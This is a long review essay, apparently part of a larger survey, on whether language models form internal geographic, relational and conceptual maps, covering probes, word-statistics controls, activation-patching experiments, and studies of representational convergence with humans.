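In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered meaningful geographic structure without trained probes. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of a few examples at one end of a scale from those at the other end, and ranked other items along the resulting direction. So few labels can't supply much of the geography, but the structure could still come from word associations.

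### Missing continents and missing centuries

Barenholtz also left out whole continents. No method could then predict the missing coordinates. All had a negative R², including Llama-2-7B, which scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were missing, the median error in longitude was more than 140 degrees for both language models and the averaged word vectors, enough to move Chicago to Central Asia.

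On an ordinary random split, the static vectors for historical figures predicted the year of death almost as well as Llama-2-7B did, with an R² of 0.80 against 0.82. When Barenholtz left out whole periods, the R² fell to −0.27 for the static vectors but was still weakly positive for Llama-2, at 0.19. Two representations can apparently be organised quite differently even when they score almost equally on familiar periods.

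He applied the same control to claims about inner states. Other researchers had found directions in 25 language models that separate sentences about pain from matched controls. With averaged word vectors, a random pain sentence ranked above a random control 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the language models. In stories that never named the character's emotion, using word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, where chance was about 8%. The language models were better than word vectors at distinguishing pain from intense pleasure. The control also doesn't address experiments in which changing a direction changes behaviour. For ontology identification, the danger is that a probe responds to harm-related words and misses harm described in bland ones.

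### Newer models

The models in these experiments are small and old compared with those in use in late 2026. The largest transformer in Barenholtz's comparison was Llama-2-7B, and he notes that larger models may hold more than a coarse sorting of places. Most of the evidence on newer models concerns their answers rather than their activations.

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving them tools or prompting them to reason step by step. The models did well at the country level, but even the best one named the city at given coordinates correctly only 23% of the time. Wrong answers were often a more famous city in the right country or region, which resembles the pattern in the probes. The test is strict, however, because a model that is 20 kilometres off may name the wrong suburb and score nothing. GPT-5.1 also calculated distances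 between coordinates almost perfectly, so the ability to calculate with coordinates is partly separate from knowing which places are located at them.

In a less formal test, the forum post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked many models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, answered "land" everywhere. A model with 7 billion parameters produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger models drew recognisable continents. A model that had only memorised the coordinates of cities should produce spots of land around those cities instead of blobs. But as one commenter objected, the training text probably included large tables of coordinates, so a model could have learned the blobs by smoothing over the tables.

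### How word counts can form a circle or a sheet

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts contain geography at all. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Their measure of association is

M(i,j) = 2 × [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

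Two words have a positive association when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Training a static word embedding roughly amounts to choosing a vector for each word so that the dot product of any two vectors matches the association between their words. A regular pattern in the associations therefore produces a regular shape in the vectors.

In Wikipedia, the association between two months of the year depends almost entirely on how far apart they are, and it falls roughly exponentially with that distance. In an invented example where a month has an association of 1 with itself and the association halves with each month of separation, January has an association of 0.5 with February and December, 0.25 with March and November, and about 0.016 with July.

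This table looks the same from every month. If every month moves one place along the calendar, nothing in the table changes, so the arrangement of the vectors can't change either. The same rotation must therefore carry January to February, February to March and so on, and twelve of these steps must lead back to the start. A rotation of 30 degrees does this and places the months on a circle. Larger rotations, such as 60 or 90 degrees, also return to the start but go round more than once a year. The vectors contain all these patterns in separate dimensions, and the strength of the pattern that goes round k times a year is the sum, over all twelve months, of

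(association with January) × cos(30° × k × months after January)

For the circle, k is 1. Months on either side of January contribute equally, so the sum is

1 + 2 × (0.5 × 0.866 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0 − 0.0625 × 0.5 − 0.03125 × 0.866) − 0.016 ≈ 1.984

The circle dominates because the next strongest pattern, which goes round twice, has a strength of only 0.984. The circle's radius is √(2 × 1.984 / 12) ≈ 0.575, which puts January at (0.50, 0.29), July opposite it at (−0.50, −0.29), and December at (0.575, 0). December is 0.30 from January, the same distance as June from July, although a calendar puts December and January at opposite ends.

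Karkada and colleagues found this circle of months in word embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the word embeddings, "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. Gemma's activations also depend on the surrounding words, which distinguish the month from the verb. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, with kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those wars.

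If the association between places depends only on the distance between them, the strongest components of their vectors vary slowly across the map and weaker ones vary faster. Because places vary in two dimensions, these components together form a curved sheet on which nearby places have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues tested this prediction with 48 American states and found good agreement with word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and an embedding model. This test was looser than the one for months, because they chose the constants by eye and left out Gemma's strongest component, which mainly picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia.

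The theory also explains why a linear probe can recover coordinates from a curved sheet. Adding slow and fast waves in the right proportions gives something close to a straight line, and each extra wave makes it straighter. For a two-dimensional map, the theory's limit on the squared error falls with the square root of the number of components, so halving that limit takes four times as many components. Representing local detail therefore takes many more components than representing broad regions.

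This makes Barenholtz's results harder to interpret. A blurred map would put most places in about the right country but order them badly within it, and so would a list of which country each place is in. The two differ at borders. Strasbourg lies across the Rhine from the German town of Kehl, so a blurred map should put it nearer to Kehl than to Bordeaux, while a list of countries should put it nearer to Bordeaux. The linear probe's failure on continents left out of its fitting doesn't show which of the two a model has, because a probe fitted to part of a curved sheet can be badly wrong about the rest, even if the sheet is accurate.

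### Are word statistics a rival to a map?

Barenholtz's comparison shows that a high probe score is not enough to establish that a network has learned more than the statistics of words, although people often argue that it is. Probes find much of the same geography in static vectors, which contain only those statistics. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a map.

A network could learn a map of the Earth from word statistics. Places that are close together share rivers, weather, languages and history, so the words in texts about them reflect distance. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, a hidden factor that affects the frequency of many words at once. For months, this factor is the time of year. It affects how often people write "ski", "beach", "hurricane" and many other words, and this shared influence arranges the network's representations of the months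 in a circle.

Karkada and colleagues tested the idea by setting the association between every pair of months to zero. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because "December" still occurs near "ski" and "August" near "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. The circle therefore reflects the seasons' effect on the whole vocabulary and doesn't depend on any particular pair of months occurring together. The researchers expect the same of geography, but this experiment covered only months.

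*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that a network can learn a map from relations without ordinary words. Park replaced the names of 5,075 real cities with arbitrary codes and trained small transformers on the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities. The training data contained no coordinates, yet linear probes could recover the cities' positions for most kinds of question. When a single network learned seven kinds of question, the main components of its activations looked like a world map even without a probe.

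But the networks didn't always use this map across different kinds of questions. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and taught the seven-task network about them through one kind of question at a time. After learning angles to the new cities, the network could also answer many other questions about them, but after learning distances, it could answer only questions about distance. A network with a single shared map should be able to work out a city's position from enough distances and then use that position to answer the other questions.

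Word statistics therefore look more like the source of a language model's map of the Earth than an alternative to it. Whether that map counts as a cognitive map depends on what the network does with it. A list of static word vectors can be arranged like the Earth, but it can't plan a detour, and a coordinate probe doesn't test whether a language model can plan one.

Karkada and colleagues point out that the lattice pattern of a grid cell's firing also looks like a sum of a few waves. They suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position would produce such waves in both shallow and deep networks. In their theory, waves appear whenever associations depend only on distance. So finding them in both a rat's brain and Gemma is good evidence that both learned from a world in which distance matters, but weak evidence that they use what they learned in the same way.

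Barenholtz proposes testing models on places whose described location differs from what their names and usual associations suggest. An invented island would work well because no training text mentions its towns, so the network would have to infer their locations from the directions in the prompt.

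## Do language models build a map of what a prompt describes?

A prompt can describe things that weren't in a language model's training data, such as an invented family, a new maze or a stranger's kitchen. To answer a question when the description doesn't state the answer, the model has to combine the facts it was given, either while it reads them or when it reaches the question.

Early tests suggested that language models were bad at building maps from prompts. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adapted planning experiments designed for people into text prompts and tested eight models, including GPT-4. The models handled some simple layouts, but in others they gave routes with connections that didn't exist or went round in loops. The researchers suggested that the models might not understand the underlying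 structure at all. Behaviour alone couldn't establish this, because a model can have an accurate map and still plan badly.

### A family of three

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked at the activations instead. They tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 14 kinds of problem, including family trees, comparisons of height, compass directions and genes that activate or repress one another. Each prompt gave two facts about three items, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relation that followed from them, such as whether Alice was Carol's grandmother. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually answered correctly. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on knowledge of particular names.

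The two facts can affect a model's answer only through the activation vectors for their words. Qin and colleagues recorded these vectors for several prompts, recombined parts of them into what they call a mosaic, and had the model answer questions from the mosaic. Unlike a probe, this method detects only information that the model can use. The main results below are for Google's Gemma-3-27B. The other models that could do the task mostly gave similar results.

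### Swapping one name

The model might store "Alice has daughter Beth" as a fact about Beth, with something like "mother: Alice" in the activations for Beth. Or it might store a nameless mother and daughter and attach the names to them separately.

To decide between these, Qin and colleagues recorded the model's vectors for a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". They then replaced the vectors for the first "Beth" with those for the first "Eve". If a daughter's vectors include her mother's name, the model should output Daisy as Eve's mother. If names attach to nameless roles, it should output Alice, because Eve has taken Beth's role as Alice's daughter.

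The model named Alice as Eve's mother and gave Daisy almost no extra probability. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the vectors for "Beth has daughter Carol" hadn't changed. It still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. When asked to name Alice's daughter, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve.

To give these answers, the model must have represented, independently of any name, that the daughter in one sentence and the mother in the other are the same person. Two separate mother-daughter pairs can't explain the answers, because only the name "Beth" would link them and Eve has a different name. A simple record of word positions can't explain them either, because the answers hardly changed when the researchers exchanged the position information for Alice and Beth in two different ways.

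Even with these controls, a role could be just a label such as "second person mentioned", because the people always appeared in the same order. The family relations would then be stored as links between these labels.

### Moving a role to another person

If names and roles are separate, the simplest way to combine them is by addition:

person's vector ≈ name + role

Qin and colleagues tested this with two more prompts, one in which Daisy was the grandmother and one in which she was the granddaughter. Subtracting one of Daisy's vectors from the other should cancel her name:

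(Daisy + granddaughter) − (Daisy + grandmother) = granddaughter − grandmother

The researchers added this difference to Alice's vectors and subtracted it from Carol's. If each vector is the sum of a name part and a role part, this should swap the two women's roles, and the model should treat Carol as the grandmother. If every combination of name and role has its own unrelated pattern, a difference computed from Daisy should not work for Alice.

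The model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles. The result held for most models and kinds of relation. The clear exceptions all involved orderings, a group that includes ages and compass directions. Qin and colleagues suspect that in those cases the words after a name carry a second copy of its role, which the edit does not change.

Unlike the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, these models had no built-in separation of structure from content, but they learned one anyway.

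### Links or coordinates?

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine updates a position code with every step. A language model could do something similar when a prompt describes a family, by working out each new person's place relative to everyone already mentioned. Or it could store each relationship separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

To test this, Qin and colleagues changed one word of the prompt to get "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. They then copied the vectors for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt into the original prompt, replacing the vectors for the same words. If the copied vectors hold a location worked out from the whole chain, the model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. If they hold only Carol's link to Beth, which is the same in both prompts, the model should still treat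 her as Alice's granddaughter.

The model mostly treated her as the granddaughter. The same pattern appeared across the other models and relations, so the models seem to rely mainly on separate links and combine them when they reach the question.

The exceptions suggest that links are only part of the explanation. The researchers also did the transplant in reverse, putting the granddaughter's vectors into the prompt about sisters. Some of Gemma's answers then followed the transplanted vectors, and others followed the prompt about sisters. The transplant even disrupted Gemma's answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother, although she was in both prompts.

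Numbering the generations shows how a coordinate could cause this. In the prompt that supplied the vectors, Alice is at 0, Beth at 1 and Carol at 2. In the prompt that received them, Beth is Alice's mother, so Beth is at −1. After the transplant, Beth and Carol are three generations apart, so Beth no longer fits as Carol's mother. A transplanted copy of a link wouldn't have this effect. Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the usual pattern in one version of the original experiment. Some models therefore appear to hold coordinate-like information alongside the links, and Qin and colleagues don't yet know why the models use it for only some questions.

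### A false memory that works in one direction

Attention retrieves information by comparing a query with the keys of earlier words and adding up the matching values. According to Qin and colleagues, a model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" in three steps. It goes from Beth's name to her role, follows the link to her mother's role, and goes from that role to a name. The first step needs names in the keys, and the last needs names in the values.

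The researchers checked this by erasing names from selected keys and values, averaging them over prompts with different names. The model still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of its earlier layers and the values of its later ones, but it failed with the opposite arrangement. Its performance stayed close to normal even when names remained in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total.

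They then edited a single step, replacing Alice's information with Daisy's in the values that lead from Alice's role to her name. If the model stores "Alice is Beth's mother" as one fact, the edit should affect its answers to questions about both Beth's mother and Alice's daughter. If the two questions use different entries, only one answer should change.

Only one answer changed. The model now named Daisy as Beth's mother, but still named Beth as Alice's daughter. No single family tree fits both answers.

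With yes-or-no questions, the researchers could change both directions at once by editing the keys for Alice's name. The model can answer such questions by comparing roles, without retrieving a name. In some other settings the edits had unexpected effects, probably because the model stores spare copies of the relation. At some stages of the erasure, either the remaining entries or the erased ones were enough for correct answers. Correcting a relation in a model's memory would require finding all these copies, as well as the entries for the reverse question.

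### Positions in smaller models

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, found much less orderly representations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models three kinds of problem in English, Chinese and Arabic. In one, the model had to locate an object from a chain of facts such as "D is behind C". In another, it had to track which way someone was facing after a series of turns. In the third, it had to work out the final coordinates after a series of moves, rotations and other operations. The models had to choose one of four answers without writing out any reasoning.

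| Problem (English) | Correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 49% | 0.37 |
| Facing direction | 28% | About 0 |
| Final coordinates | 62% | 0.40 |

Guessing would give 25%. The probe scores come from the paper's results table. For final coordinates, the paper's text gives a lower score than the table, about 0.25.

We would expect this difference between position and direction if the probe were reading simple word counts. Each "move right" shifts the final position by the same amount until a rotation or reflection intervenes, so a weighted sum of the moves gives a rough estimate of position. Facing direction repeats after four right turns, which no weighted sum of turns can capture. An and colleagues report no baseline for word counts alone, so it's unclear how much of the 0.40 requires any spatial computation by the model. The probe's failure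 to find direction is more credible, since the model also performed close to chance on those questions.

Some of the position information does affect the model's answers. When An and colleagues replaced activations in the middle layers with those from a prompt with one move changed, the answers shifted towards the new destination. The information faded in the final layers, which they interpret as weak integration into the answer. But the model's next token was only a letter from A to D, so coordinates were of little use in those layers.

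Probe results can differ greatly from a model's behaviour. Llama-3-8B chose the correct letter at most 4% of the time, far below chance, probably because it wasn't answering in the required form. Its best probes for position still scored about as well as Qwen's.

An and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that the three kinds of problem shared, and found only 12–18% overlap. They contrast this with biological maps, which they describe as a common basis for many spatial tasks. Autoencoder features are unstable, which may partly explain the low overlap.

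This contradicts Qin and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They found the same scheme of names, roles and links in many kinds of relation, but each kind could still have its own directions in activation space. To test directly whether different kinds share directions, researchers could take a role vector from a family prompt and add it to a prompt about heights.

### Do directions add up?

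Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim for a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They averaged the model's activations over sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to get one vector for each spatial relation. They added the vectors for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the vector for "diagonally above and to the right". Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, averaged 0.99 across four such diagonals.

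That figure applies only after the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions chosen to capture the spatial relations. In the full activation space, the similarity was 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. The sum therefore matches the spatial part of a diagonal but misses much of the rest.

Tehenan and colleagues also added these direction vectors to the model's activations and asked it where an object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74% of trials overall. It did so in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind". Because the answer was the name of the direction, the edit could have worked by making that word more likely, without moving anything on an internal map. The role-swap experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the answer, so the model had to combine the new role with the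 rest of the family.

### Maps that form through repetition

Qin and colleagues stated each relation once, but in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B many examples of each link. They placed ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a grid and prompted the model with a long random walk between neighbouring words, without mentioning the grid. At first, the words' activations reflected their usual meanings. As the walk grew longer, the activations shifted until their two main components looked like the grid. When the researchers put the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the usual order still dominated, and the new one appeared in weaker components.

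A simple process could produce this apparent map with coordinates. In a random walk, the word before "bird" is always one of its neighbours on the grid. Suppose attention adds half the average of its neighbours' vectors to each word's vector. Any pattern that is nearly the same for neighbouring words is then multiplied by up to 1.5, while a pattern that reverses from each word to the next is halved. After several layers, the slowly varying patterns dominate, and on a grid these are roughly its two axes. Karkada and colleagues found the same kind of slowly varying pattern in the word statistics of large collections of text. Here, the statistics come from a single prompt. The grid-like picture shows which words the model has linked, but not whether it uses the two axes to answer anything.

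Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) gives a clearer example of a model using a coordinate. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is a series of tokens of varying length, not an image of the page. The paper identifies features that each respond to a certain range of positions along the line, much as a place cell responds to one part of a room. The ranges of neighbouring features overlap, and they get wider further along the line.

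Together these features trace a curve through a few dimensions. Some attention heads rotate the curve to compare the current position with the line's width, which gives an estimate of the space left. The model then compares that space with the length of the next word. When the researchers changed the represented position, the model's line breaks changed too. Adding up token lengths to track a position is path integration along one dimension, so a language model can evidently maintain a coordinate as it reads. However, the model needs this coordinate at almost every word, whereas it may never be asked how Alice is related to Carol.

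### Longer descriptions

A family of three is the smallest structure that allows an unstated inference. Larger structures require a model to combine many links in succession. If it combines them only at the end, it has a fixed number of layers in which to do so, unless it writes out intermediate steps.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, asked four commercial models for the shortest path through mazes. They presented each maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters, with "#" for a wall. The table gives the scores for the smallest mazes (5×5).

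| Model | List, immediate answer | List, step by step | Character grid, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% |

For three of the four models, writing out the steps made a very large difference, but only when the maze was given as a list of connections rather than a grid of characters. On nine-by-nine mazes, Gemini's scores with step-by-step reasoning fell to 42% for the list and 14% for the grid. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust spatial world model, since the same maze should be equally easy in either form. But the models may just be worse at converting the grid into a graph than at finding the path, and the list is already a graph. GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both formats, but solved only about a third of the mazes in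 each.

The models also made little use of their earlier answers. In one test, three questions compared distances between the corners and the centre of a maze, so some of the work on the first two could help with the third. An automated judge scored the models' reuse of information between 0 and 23 out of 100. When the fourth question in a series repeated the first, Gemini usually redid its entire search, but Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis. Repeating a calculation suggests that a model hasn't stored the result in a form it readily uses, but it doesn't show that the model has no map.

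In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in eight languages on descriptions of furnished homes. Some questions asked for single facts about objects, and others asked how directions change when the viewer turns or moves. Wherever a model got more than 40% of the single facts right, it scored less than half as high on the viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the single facts right but only about a quarter of the viewpoint questions.

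Several of the same models were much better at writing out a home as a graph showing which objects were in or on others. GPT-4o scored 97% for the objects and 88% for the links between them. A model that stores links would be expected to show this pattern, because turning round changes which objects are on the left but not which are in the drawer.

People did no better on the viewpoint questions, though. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of them to at least three native speakers of each language, who weren't allowed to take notes, and they scored 0% in every language. Skipped questions counted as wrong and the groups were tiny, so the zeros are a poor measure of human ability. But they do show that failing these questions isn't a sign that a model's representation is unlike a human's. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points.

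Language models now do better than CogEval found in 2023, at least when they can reason in writing about a clearly stated graph. Neither of these two studies tested any of the strongest models available by late 2026, so the scores are probably too low for current systems.

### Comparison with the human dispute

Qin and colleagues' transplants resemble the wormhole maze that Warren and colleagues used to test whether people store coordinates or links. Both studies used an inconsistent structure, in which following the links would give a different answer from reading off a location. The people and the models both mostly followed the links. In one of Qin and colleagues' settings, the links also had lengths, as in Warren and colleagues' labelled graph. The larger models could infer an age difference of two years from two statements that one person was a year older than another.

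Language models also seem to mix both forms, as Peer and colleagues describe in people. They seem to hold some coordinate-like information about families, and they keep track of their position when breaking lines of text, much as Baumgartner and colleagues' foraging model did on its grids.

The reasons may differ between transformers and animals, however. A transformer keeps the keys and values for every earlier word, so it loses almost nothing by leaving two links uncombined. A walking animal has no such record of its route, and a running estimate of its position is a compact substitute. If this is right, transformers should compute coordinates mainly where they need the same quantity repeatedly. No one has tested that prediction directly. One test would be to ask for every person's generation after each sentence of a long family history.

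The three-person map passes four of the five tests for a cognitive map. Edits change the model's answers as predicted, the structure carries over to meaningless names, and the model infers relations that the prompt doesn't state. Qin and colleagues also didn't need a separate probe, because they recombined activations. They couldn't test whether the code is the same when different routes lead to the same place, because their prompts contained only one route from Alice to Carol.

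A graph of this kind makes it harder to read a model's understanding from its activations. A probe can test for Carol's role or for the link between Beth and Carol. But if the model combines links only when a question requires it, it may not store a value for "Alice's granddaughter" until someone asks about her.

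## How far do human and machine concepts agree beyond space?

Anyone can look up a city's latitude, so a probe for latitude can be checked against the correct answer. Most concepts that people care about, such as "furniture" or "cruelty", have no agreed coordinates. Researchers can still give the same items to two networks, or to a network and a person, and compare how each one arranges them. Agreement between two networks isn't evidence about people, because both networks could differ from us in the same way.

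### Distances and neighbours

Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, measures how far apart every pair of items is in each of two systems, then correlates the two lists of distances. It never compares the two systems' vectors directly, so one set can come from neurons and the other from a transformer. A related method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses similarities instead of distances. It scores 1 when the two systems' tables of similarities match apart from their overall scale.

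A different method ignores distances and compares only neighbours. For each item, the researcher lists the k nearest items in each system and counts how many are on both lists:

score = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists) / k

In the following invented example, the two methods give opposite results. The numbers are distances between four concepts in two systems.

| Pair | System A | System B |
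|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 9 |
| Car and truck | 9 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Each of the other three pairs | 10 | 10 |

In both systems, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the truck, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the correlation between the two lists of six distances is almost exactly 0. System A barely distinguishes cats from dogs, and system B barely distinguishes cars from trucks. We could use either system to find which of the other three things is most like a cat, but we would need the distances to judge whether it is safe to treat that thing and the cat alike.

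### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption record the same scene, so a network that predicts either photographs or captions well should represent the scenes behind them. Huh and colleagues tested this by giving images to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. More capable language models arranged the captions in a way that more closely matched how the vision networks arranged the images.

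The idea is attractive for ontology identification because if all capable learners, including people, form much the same representation, then a capable network should contain human concepts. But the experiment tested the idea only for networks, and even the claim about networks has since been narrowed.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because size itself raises the scores. One cause is width, the number of entries in each activation vector. When the vectors are long compared with the number of items, even two unrelated sets of vectors get a CKA score well above 0. The other cause is depth. Since nobody knows which layers of two networks correspond, researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have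 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and found the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The corrected score is

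corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with anything below the threshold counted as 0. This has the same form as Garg's measure of headroom, with chance agreement as the floor.

Across 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, tested on 1,024 images with captions, the CKA score rose with the language model's capability. The correlation was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. For another measure based on overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Neighbour scores need little correction because the score expected by chance depends on the number of neighbours, not the network's width. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, that chance score is about 1%.

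Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near one another, but not on distances, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They wrote that the global trend "largely disappears", which is fairer than saying it vanished, because a correlation of 0.45 remains. The language models date from 2022 and 2023, and the trend could look different in current ones.

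### Does only the local structure agree?

Measuring shared neighbours takes into account only which items are closest to each other, not how far apart they are, while CKA covers all pairs and depends on how similar they are. Either difference could therefore explain the contrast between their results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two by measuring relational structure (which items count as related) and metric geometry (how far apart they are), each at a local and a global scale.

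Their global measure of relational structure builds a skeleton of links for each network. It starts with all the items unlinked and repeatedly adds the shortest link that joins two separate groups, until everything is connected. Each skeleton has one link fewer than there are items. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' skeletons. In the example above, both skeletons consist of cat–dog, car–truck and dog–car, so the score is again 1.

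You et al. used the same 1,024 images and captions and the same kind of correction. All 204 pairs of networks agreed more than expected by chance on both neighbours and skeletons, and both scores generally rose with model size. The pairs ranked almost identically on the two scores, with a correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the skeleton is less global than it sounds. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so with 1,024 items, at least 512 of the 1,023 links are local. Some of the very high correlation between the two scores follows from how the researchers defined them. The remaining links connect the larger groups, so the measure adds something, but it is little evidence of whether two networks agree on the distance between, say, animals and vehicles.

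To bring distances back in, You and colleagues gave each shared link partial credit according to how well the networks agreed on its length:

credit = e^(−|log(length in A) − log(length in B)| / τ)

They first rescaled the distances in each network so that its overall size didn't matter. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 1, the example's cat–dog link, whose lengths are 1 and 9, would get a credit of 1/9. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained on average.

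| τ | Credit for lengths that differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement kept | Skeleton agreement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Less than 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that the formula itself causes part of the steep fall. The losses in the first two rows are about what one would expect if the networks' lengths for shared links typically differed by 10–20%. That is closer agreement than "structure over geometry" in the paper's title suggests, but it may not mean much, because distances between points in spaces with very many dimensions tend to be similar anyway. The better evidence is that the scores rose less with model size as the test became stricter. Larger networks agree more about which items are related, but their agreement about exact distances improves much less.

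Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that applying it to the best match across layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, and that global convergence remains an open question. They also order the measures of agreement by strength, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and full convergence at the top. Evidence for the weakest kind of agreement therefore can't establish the strongest, whichever correction researchers use.

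### What the agreement might come from

Two models can score well above chance on similarity just because they received the same text. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained transformer has random weights, but prompts with many words in common still produce similar activations in it. A chance baseline made by shuffling the items doesn't account for this effect, because shuffling breaks the correspondence that produces the agreement, so an untrained network would be a better baseline.

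The same explanation works less well for images and captions, because an image shares no words with its caption. Something in the scene, or in how people photograph and describe scenes, must connect them. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that a match between two patterns doesn't settle what either one represents. It calls for studying how a representation functions in the whole system. Editing activations is one way to do that.

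### How people and networks group objects

To compare networks with people, researchers need a task that both can do. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a car, and picks the one that fits least, which leaves the most similar pair. Whether two objects are paired depends on the third, so many such choices reveal a good deal about how the participant groups things.

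Researchers can turn the choices into a list of dimensions. They give each object a score on each dimension, such as how closely it relates to food or how metallic it is, and never let a score be negative. The similarity between objects i and j is then

s(i,j) = x_i1 x_j1 + x_i2 x_j2 + x_i3 x_j3 + …

and the model predicts that a participant will choose i and j as the closest pair, with k as the odd one out, with probability

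e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

If the similarity is 3 for cat and dog and 1 for each of the other pairs, the car should be the odd one out 79% of the time. A computer adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Researchers don't choose the dimensions in advance, so they name them afterwards by looking at the objects that score highest on each.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 everyday objects from language models, including one that could also process images. From these choices they derived 66 dimensions that describe the objects, most of which people could easily interpret. The objects fell into groups such as animals and food, much as people group them. Their arrangement also matched patterns of activity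 in areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces. However, people drew on both appearance and meaning, whereas the language models relied more on an object's category.

These dimensions describe the models' answers, though, and a model trained on millions of human descriptions of cats and trucks could produce humanlike answers through many different internal processes. For ontology identification, researchers also need to find the dimensions in the activations.

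In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) instead started from the activations of a network trained to classify photographs. They used the similarities between its activation vectors to decide which of three images was the odd one out. They then derived the network's dimensions from these choices, and the human dimensions from people's choices. Some of the network's dimensions were about meaning, but dimensions of visual appearance, such as shape or colour, dominated. The human dimensions were much more about meaning.

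Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret on their own, but a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed substantial differences. A dimension whose ten highest-scoring images are all animals seems to represent the concept "animal", yet it may give low scores to most fish and high scores to some fur coats. The labels that researchers give to sparse autoencoder features can be misleading in the same way.

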